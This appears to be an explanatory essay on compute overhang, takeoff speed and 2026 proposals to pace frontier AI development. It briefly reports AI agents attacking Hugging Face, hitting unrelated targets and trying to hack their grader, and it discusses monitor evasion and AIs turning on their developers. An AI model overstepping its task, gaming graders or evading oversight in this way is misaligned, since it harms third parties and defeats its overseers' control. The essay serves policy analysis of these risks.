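One compute surplus appears at the end of every large training run, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so the compute used to train a model on D tokens could generate about 3D tokens, whatever the model's size.

Suppose a company trains a model on 40 trillion tokens in 100 days. Over the next 100 days, it could use the same chips to generate 120 trillion tokens with the model. One copy running continuously at 40 tokens a second generates about 350 million tokens in that time, so the company could run roughly 350,000 copies at once.

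*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 LessWrong post, predicts that the hardware used to train the first AGI will be able to run about a million copies of it. Meta trained one version of its Llama 3 model on about 24,000 chips, each of which can generate around 2,000 tokens a second. At 40 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for 1.2 million copies. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives a seemingly much smaller ratio, with tens of thousands of chips for training and a few dozen for each running instance. Most of the difference arises because one instance can serve many users at once. The real number may be lower than either calculation suggests, because chips often run short of memory before they run short of arithmetic capacity.

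The surplus also grows with model size. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model three times as large needs nine times the compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the chips that trained it can run three times as many copies. Long reasoning has the opposite effect. The technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if good performance requires more inference compute, a developer can serve fewer copies of each new model at once. If a task takes 100 times as many reasoning tokens, the 350,000 copies can do only as much work as 3,500 could before.

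Running more copies of a model doesn't make it smarter, but it matters if the model can already do valuable work, such as AI research, because a company could then add hundreds of thousands of researchers in a day. Chips running those researchers can't also run their experiments, though, so compute would limit research most just when labour became plentiful.

### How the idea developed

Hans Moravec and others extrapolated hardware trends and argued that once computers as powerful as a human brain became cheap, the software would follow within a few decades. This argument implies human-level AI before 2060. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) considered it and asked what would happen if the software turned out to be harder to develop than the hardware.

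*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises the argument that the size of the jump depends on whether hardware or software holds AI back. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need nearly the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have little left over to run more copies, and at first the AI can grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving long after it is good enough for human-level AI. For example, if the hardware for one human-level AI becomes affordable in 2030, the software takes until 2050, and computing per dollar doubles every two years, then the budget for one copy in 2030 will run 2^10, or about a thousand, copies from the first day.

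Sandberg concluded that the transition to human-level AI would be fairly gradual if it came early and sharp if it came late, and that it is hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth transition. He suspected that software was the obstacle, since hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and AI had improved far less. To avoid a late, sharp transition, he considered speeding up work on software or on simulating human brains. He also mentioned deliberately slowing Moore's law, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

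This argument assumes that people develop hardware and software separately. Deep learning has made the two much harder to separate, because a trained model is software that takes an enormous amount of hardware to produce. If companies are already training on nearly all the chips they can get, they have no thousandfold surplus of computing power for a better model to use. But the chips they used to train a model will still be enough to run many copies of it.

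Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon discussed the idea as "computing overhang" in their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) considers what might happen if computers keep improving while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" to find. Once somebody finds them, AIs could spread across the existing hardware until they outnumber humans, and might think thousands or millions of times faster than humans.

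Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, made overhang part of a more general account of takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be very low around the human level, partly because a project could buy much more hardware and partly because an AI that had learned to read could quickly absorb the whole internet.

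A commenter in the reading group objected that developers would already have used both of these easy gains. An AI would be unlikely to reach human level without first reading most of the internet, and its makers would have bought plenty of hardware if it was cheap and useful. The objection has held up very well for text, which companies now use up in pretraining, long before a model reaches human level. It has held up less well for hardware, because a company that trains a model on every chip it owns can then use those chips to run a huge number of copies of the model.

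### GPT-3 and the money nobody had spent

In a 2020 post on LessWrong, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones argued that GPT-3 had revealed an overhang of money. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so any of them could have afforded to spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger. Jones thought GPT-3 would trigger such projects within months.

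He also considered what might prevent them, and chips looked like one of the more serious limits. GPT-3 had needed about 1 per cent of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so a project 100 times larger would take a whole quarter's supply. Several companies attempting this at once would exhaust the market.

Nine months later, nobody had come close, and Jones described his own post as "shrill". He still believed the money was there, but persuading the people who controlled it had proved much harder than he expected. GPT-4, which used about 70 times GPT-3's compute, came out in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. At the usual growth rate of fivefold a year, a 70-fold increase takes 2.6 years. Companies eventually spent the money Jones had pointed to, but too slowly to cause a jump.

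### A five-year pause

The usual worry about overhang concerns a pause in AI development, during which chips would keep improving but nobody would train a larger model. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years during a five-year pause, and every restriction then ended overnight, a company could buy about 5.7 times (2^2.5) as much computing power as before the pause with the same budget.

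The result is very different if the company's compute grows with the supply of chips. Annual chip output has recently doubled every nine months. Five years at that pace is 6.7 doublings, so output would be about 100 times larger, and a company that kept its share could train with about 100 times the compute.

| What happens during the pause | Compute for the next model | Equivalent in ordinary growth | Fall in loss |
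|---|---|---|---|
| Chip output doubles every 9 months | 102 times | 2.9 years | 21% |
| Chip output doubles every 18 months | 10 times | 1.4 years | 11% |
| Budget stays fixed and computing per dollar doubles every 2 years | 5.7 times | 1.1 years | 8% |

The third column assumes that training compute normally grows fivefold a year, and the last column uses the exponent of 0.050 that OpenAI measured in 2020. In the top row, the first model after the pause would be a bigger step up in compute than GPT-4 was from GPT-3. In the bottom row, the step would be about as big as the one companies now take in a year.

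The top row is hard to believe, because AI companies are the main buyers of these chips. If output grew 102-fold while the price of computing fell by a factor of 5.7, buyers would spend 18 times as much at the end of the pause as at the start. Eighteen times today's AI investment is about 16 per cent of world output. Investors would have to provide this money while the law prevented anyone from building a better model.

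Demand for chips wouldn't vanish, however. A ban on training larger models needn't stop companies from selling access to existing models, and more people might use them every year. The total stock of chips would also keep growing even if annual production stayed at its present level. If production has been growing 2.5-fold a year and old chips keep working, five more years at the present level would raise the world's total computing power to about four times what it is today. Companies could switch some of these chips from serving customers to training as soon as the pause ended.

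The rules of the pause may matter more than the chips. If the pause limits only the size of training runs, researchers can keep improving algorithms in small ones. A threefold gain in efficiency each year, which is at the low end of recent estimates, would compound to 243-fold over five years. Combined with 5.7 times the physical compute, that would make effective compute almost 1,400 times larger. This estimate is probably too high, since many improvements can be confirmed only in large runs, but the overhang from algorithms could still easily be larger than the overhang from hardware.

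Companies would also have to be able to use all this compute at once. Stein-Perlman (2023), in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, contrasts two simple models of what happens after a pause. A company either catches up with where it would have been without the pause, or resumes from where it stopped, at its old rate. He expects the outcome to fall between the two, partly because each training run teaches developers how to do the next. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for a company that had done one of 10^27 the year before. A pause would also cut off some of the revenue, investment and talent that new models attract.

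A shortage of text could be another obstacle, since a training run 100 times larger than Grok 4's would need more text than Epoch AI's central estimate of all usable public text.

A jump happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies find a way around it. Stein-Perlman lists several reasons a government might lift a restriction abruptly, including a court ruling, an expiry date and alarm at a rival country's progress. If the government instead let the largest permitted training run grow fivefold each year, training compute would grow no faster after the pause than before it, however many chips had piled up.

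### The search for precedents

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for other technologies that had caught up quickly after a pause. He used a database of 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production, and 21 case studies that AI Impacts had compiled for its work on discontinuities. He examined several hundred graphs for a steady trend that stopped for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, and then rose unusually fast because an important input had improved in the meantime. He concluded that there were no examples of overhang in other technologies.

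The closest match was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during and after the war. In 1963 a jet-powered car first broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, but they never quite returned to the old trend and then stalled again. Heninger adds that few people put much money into the record, so in a more important field somebody might have tried a jet engine sooner.

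The graph for optical fibre looks even more like an overhang, with a pause and then a rapid return to the trend. But the technology itself caused the delay, because one generation of cables needed three changes to work together, while most earlier generations had needed one. Heninger also considered Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933 and then ended completely. He couldn't find usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

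He offers three explanations for the lack of examples, and calls them speculative. First, governments seldom lift restrictions completely. For instance, American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the guidelines that replaced the ban were stricter than the rules before it. Second, a ban destroys excitement about a technology, so investors leave and students choose other careers. Third, the input may stop improving if its main customer stops buying. Record-breaking cars make up very little of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is the only market for Google's TPU chips.

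He also points to nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the United States until safety regulation became stricter. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut construction costs tenfold. Nobody expects the millionfold cut implied by extending the 1960s trend to today.

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. This difference is real, and it makes the jet engine a better comparison for AI than optical fibre. But AI companies' spending is part of why compute gets cheaper so quickly, which weakens the objection.

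Another commenter suggested warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped the building of battleships while aircraft kept improving, and in the Second World War the United States built more than a hundred aircraft carriers. Heninger found that the tonnage figures were unreliable and argued that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. The example may still be relevant to AI, since a war or an arms race is one of the more likely reasons a pause might collapse, and governments would then spend far more.

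The study gives good reason not to assume that a pause leads to a jump. But it can't show that a jump is unlikely, because very few of its hundreds of graphs include a pause that had an outside cause and then ended completely. Of the two clearest cases, the land speed record showed a burst of catch-up growth, and Prohibition left no price data to judge by. Heninger still considers a hardware overhang plausible after a pause in AI, but not the most likely outcome.

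### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has paused some of its own training twice, but too briefly to test any of this. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Over those 11 days, chip output would have risen by about 3 per cent at its recent rate of growth, and the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have risen by less than half a point at its usual pace.

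## The case for scaling early, premise by premise

In his 2023 essay for OpenAI, Altman classified possible futures by whether AGI came soon or late and whether the takeoff after it was fast or slow. Many people at the company, he wrote, thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". If AGI came soon, he expected companies to coordinate more easily and the smaller compute overhang to make the takeoff slower. A slow takeoff would give people time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it.

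His case for an early AGI depends on it making a slow takeoff more likely. If takeoff were equally slow either way, a late AGI would be better, since people would have more time before it began. Two outsiders who tried to state the case at its strongest, without fully accepting it, made this explicit and identified four premises the argument needs. A slow, continuous takeoff has to be safer than a sudden one, and it has to be more likely if AGI comes soon. Time during the takeoff has to be worth more than the time given up before it. And the companies that lead now have to be better at coordinating than whoever would lead later. Even if all four premises hold, the safest of the four boxes could still be very dangerous.

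### Whether a slow takeoff is safer

Altman argues in his essay that companies should release weaker systems first and learn from mistakes while the stakes are low, so that nobody has just one chance to get it right. Gradual progress also helps because developers hope to use each model to check the next one, which works only if the jump between them is small enough for the older model to follow what the newer one is doing.

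Events in the summer of 2026 fit this picture quite well, because a weak version of the danger came first and changed the minds of people who could do something about it. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can prepare.

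Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think gradual progress offers much less protection than this suggests. They answer the overhang argument on their If Anyone Builds It website, in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, by returning to the example of human evolution. It was gradual at every step but far too fast for other animals to adapt, and industrialisation was faster still. Gradual change therefore protects only those who can react as fast as it happens.

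The website also doubts that people will learn to build safe AIs by being exposed to smarter and smarter ones, because developers grow AIs rather than design them, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers want. That seems too pessimistic about what people can learn from failures, given how much attention the Hugging Face attack received. But people can learn from an incident only about the kinds of failure that models of that ability show. If an AI would turn on its developers only when it could win, its weaker versions might all behave well.

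### Whether early AGI makes a slow takeoff likelier

Altman argues that companies that scale early use up spare computing power as it appears, while waiting lets it pile up into an overhang. If Anyone Builds It raises the most direct objection, which is that Altman offered this argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. The book takes this as proof that the argument was an excuse. His motives don't settle whether the argument is right, but the added hardware matters to the argument itself, because using a larger share of the world's chips shrinks the overhang and building more chips enlarges it. A company that does both reduces the overhang only if its training runs grow faster than the supply of chips.

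Altman's defenders can reply that a chip that is already in use isn't part of an overhang. This is true of a chip in a training run, but less so of one that serves customers, because its owner can switch it within days to training or to running automated AI researchers.

Recent figures suggest that the supply of compute has grown faster than training runs have. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Nine months on Colossus 2 would provide about 140 times that amount. Anthropic's biggest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and if companies had held back since 2023, there would also be fewer chips. Still, after nearly four years of rapid scaling, training runs could suddenly become much larger.

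A second objection is that even if companies used every chip, better algorithms could still create an overhang. The first very capable AI might need a large share of the world's computing power just to run. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that it might then discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. The website bases this on how much less efficient current hardware is than the brain. A person runs on about 100 watts, while Colossus 2 uses as much power as 10 million people. If a new algorithm made the AI 1,000 times more efficient, chips that had been fully occupied by one copy would have room for 999 more.

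The best reply is again that compute is a bottleneck. An AGI that uses nearly all the hardware has little left for experiments to test its ideas. How much this would slow it down is as uncertain as it is for AI research in general. The reply fails if the AI needs little compute to run, because the chips that trained it can then run many copies.

### What two models of takeoff imply

In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy in which AI improves continuously as effective compute grows. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that getting from the first to the second would require 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year (five times the physical compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency),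 that would take about 3.4 years. Davidson thought growth might reach 100-fold a year as investment rose and AI took over research, which would cut the time to two years.

The table gives his probabilities for takeoffs of different lengths, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. The two columns are based on different assumptions about how much compute it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms.

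| Length of takeoff | If AGI needs about 10^36 FLOP | If AGI needs about 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If AGI is easy to build, it comes sooner and the takeoff is faster, because today's systems are then already close to AGI and the gap between partly and fully capable AI can't be very large. This goes against Altman's pairing of short timelines with slow takeoff. Anyone who learns that AGI is a few years away should expect a faster takeoff than they did before. For example, suppose AGI arrives in 2029 from a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold every year since 2020, AGI would have taken about 4 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The odds then lie somewhere between the two columns.

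However, if AGI is equally hard to build in both cases, Davidson's model gives the opposite relationship. In a slower takeoff, AI starts to speed up research at a lower level of ability, so its help arrives earlier and brings AGI forward. In his simulations, making the takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years. Altman's pairing of early AGI with a slow takeoff can therefore hold, but that doesn't mean a company can slow the takeoff by hurrying. Both result from the technology itself, because moderately capable AI is much easier to build than AGI.

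One part of Davidson's model does support scaling early. In the model, takeoffs of less than a year depend heavily on companies quickly raising the share of the world's chips that they use for training. A company that has already raised its share has less room to raise it further.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines the effect of spending more before takeoff and finds that it could make things worse. It treats capability as a sum:

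capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level. If companies reach that level by spending ten times more, they do so with hardware and software that are together ten times less efficient, which leaves more efficiency improvements still to be made when takeoff begins. Software improvements are the most worrying, because AI researchers can make them quickly without building factories.

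Heavy spending also leaves more chips on which to run those researchers. In the model, a training budget 100 times larger means ten times as many copies afterwards. The model assumes that ten times as many copies make software progress only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten), because identical researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

The main comparison triples the rate at which companies use up their spare capacity to invest before takeoff. Without the extra copies, the peak speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. With them, it rises from 24 to 52. The absolute speeds mean very little, since many of the inputs are arbitrary. The relative change matters more: peak speed more than doubles with the extra copies, which account for most of the increase. If timelines are long enough for spending to reach its ceiling before takeoff, spending earlier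 makes no difference to the speed. Scaling early therefore backfires when AGI arrives early, which is the outcome Altman prefers.

The post is, by its own account, 33 hours' work and may be wrong in important ways. A commenter objected that its model treats the amount companies could spend as fixed, when it actually doubles every couple of years as the world makes more chips. Including this growth favours Altman, because spending early gives the overhang less time to grow, and it might reverse the model's result. The extra copies also matter less if each one has to reason at length.

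Neither model shows that scaling early slows takeoff, but the second gives a reason to care how companies scale. Reaching a given ability through better algorithms leaves fewer improvements for AI researchers to find than reaching it with a bigger budget. If Anthropic's models owe more to better methods than to huge training runs, its approach should make takeoff more gradual on this account, even though it leaves more hardware unused.

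### Whether time during takeoff is worth more

Giving up a year before takeoff to gain a few months during it makes sense only if those months are much more useful. There are good reasons to think they are. Safety researchers could experiment on powerful systems instead of guessing about them, and governments tend to regulate technologies they can already see. People also learn to live with AI mostly by using it.

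Amodei makes much the same argument about the 2023 calls for a pause. He thinks a pause made little sense then because the models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

Against this, If Anyone Builds It points to Soares's view that alignment research requires serial effort, meaning some steps can't begin until others are finished. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety method takes six years of steps that must be done in order, plus work that today's researchers could divide among themselves and finish in 14 years. Ten times as many researchers would cut the 14 years to 1.4, but the whole project would still take 7.4 years. A slow takeoff of three years would be too short, however many AI assistants helped. Researchers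 would then need the years before the takeoff too, because they couldn't make up that time later.

The reply is that AI assistants would think faster as well as being numerous, so the steps that consist of thinking would also take less time. But some steps involve waiting for a long training run or watching how a system behaves after release, and faster thought doesn't shorten those. People would also have to check the safety research at human speed before relying on it, unless they already trusted the AIs that produced it.

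The trade-off also changes as AI improves. In 2023, the valuable period was still ahead, so hurrying towards it made some sense. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong. If he is right, the valuable period has begun, and companies that keep hurrying are using up the time that Altman's argument was supposed to protect.

### Whether early leaders coordinate more easily

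In 2023, a few Western companies led the field, and most openly acknowledged the risks. Training took so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was doing it. If AGI came late, there might be more developers, some of them less cautious, and agreements between Western and Chinese companies would be harder to reach.

Scaling early can also create rivals, which makes coordination harder. ChatGPT, for example, turned Google into a rival. Axios compares AI companies' position in 2026 to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down.

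Large training runs may also be less conspicuous than they were. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worries that Anthropic's disclosure undermines agreements that depend on monitoring big computing clusters. At 40 per cent efficiency, about 29,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of Colossus 2, can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. According to a reply, the disclosure covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models but perhaps not the most capable ones, so monitoring might still catch the runs that matter most.

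So far, though, the leading companies have coordinated more than a simple prisoner's dilemma would predict. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for slower progress in September. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that the companies have agreed, under a White House accord, to establish standards and best practices for safety. This is some evidence for Altman's 2023 premise, since coordination is easier when only a few chief executives have to agree. But support is easy to express, and theirs came after a frightening incident rather than from the early leaders' natural caution.

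Karpf also objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Amodei accepts that governments have to be involved, partly because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

### The proposals to pace the frontier

By late 2026, the debate had moved from whether to scale early to how companies could slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. In his 2023 essay defending short timelines, Altman had already written that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows, and that they should slow down together at critical moments.

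Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down now. One is the Hugging Face attack. The other is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it helps build the next generation of AI. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used the time for safety work.

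His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify them.

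Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. Another of his proposals would have companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states might then build it first. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

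### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki suggested a more specific way to slow development when he published OpenAI's loss data on 22 November. Developers would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

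*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast that further transformative abilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what they will be, and he expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well by then. OpenAI would reach 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) at its pace since early 2026, or about a year and a half after it at its average pace since GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so it could reach this range sooner than either estimate.

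A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute because it applies however a company improves its models. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company that keeps within a fixed compute limit can still train much better models every year.

Anthropic welcomed the idea of shared measures, and Kaplan describes loss as an excellent research tool. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit. Loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Companies could also change their training to worsen the measured loss without making the model worse. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning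 environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that companies could find better training methods while a limit is in force. This is the overhang argument applied to algorithms instead of chips.

Kaplan would therefore track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each addresses a gap in Pachocki's proposal but has its own problems. For example, a test of overall capability gives a company an incentive to hide what its model can do.

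Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the most detailed assessment in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project. They consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They agree that companies could game it, for example with a model that never writes the letter "Z". Such a model gives that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on any text that contains a "Z" is infinite, however capable it is. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but other cases are less clear. A company might, for good reasons, switch to a training method that doesn't aim at predicting the next token.

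They also think post-training alone may be enough to turn a current pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build even smarter AIs despite the limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown has to cover more than loss.

Larsen and colleagues fully accept Anthropic's worry about the overhang. Unless companies also limit algorithmic research, they will keep making discoveries that they can't yet use. Somebody could leak or steal these discoveries, which would help developers who don't observe the limit. If a company broke the agreement, or the agreement lapsed, progress could return very quickly to near its original path.

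They nevertheless favour the proposal, partly because nearly every way of slowing AI leaves an overhang. If companies move chips away from AI research, they can move them back. If they delay using a finished model, as Amodei suggests, its abilities build up unused. Rejecting every policy that creates an overhang would mean never slowing down.

### When an overhang outweighs the time gained

Larsen and colleagues state that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time gained first. A rough calculation shows how hard this condition is to meet.

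Let P be the length of a delay, and let J be the amount of ordinary progress that companies catch up on when it ends. Assume the worst case, in which they catch up all at once, so that people lose the whole of J. If a year at those later levels of capability is worth w times as much as a year now, the delay does net harm when:

w × J > P

The table gives J for each year of delay, assuming that effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year and that computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

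| What continues during the delay | Progress regained at once, per year of delay | Delay does harm if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing only | 1.5 months | 7.8 |
| Cheaper computing, and algorithms that improve threefold a year | 6 months | 1.9 |
| The same algorithms, and compute that doubles every nine months | 9 months | 1.3 |

The middle row is probably the closest to a limit on loss. On those assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile unless a year at the later levels is worth nearly twice as much as a year now. Someone who thinks we can learn little about dangerous models from today's, as Amodei thought of the models of 2023, could well believe a later year is worth that much. That is harder to believe for someone who agrees with him that current models are already worth studying closely.

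The first row shows why Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much better if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. With algorithmic research frozen too, the delay would do harm only if a later year were worth almost eight times as much as a year now. But a research freeze would be far harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs, because researchers can test many ideas on a small number of chips.

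The calculation leaves out theft of the unused discoveries, which would make the delay look worse. It also exaggerates the harm in two ways. First, post-training could continue under a limit on loss, so companies would use some of their improvements as they went along. Second, companies may never catch up all at once. Larsen and colleagues point out that a limit might last, or governments and companies might lift it only in stages, in which case people would gain the early time without losing all the later time.
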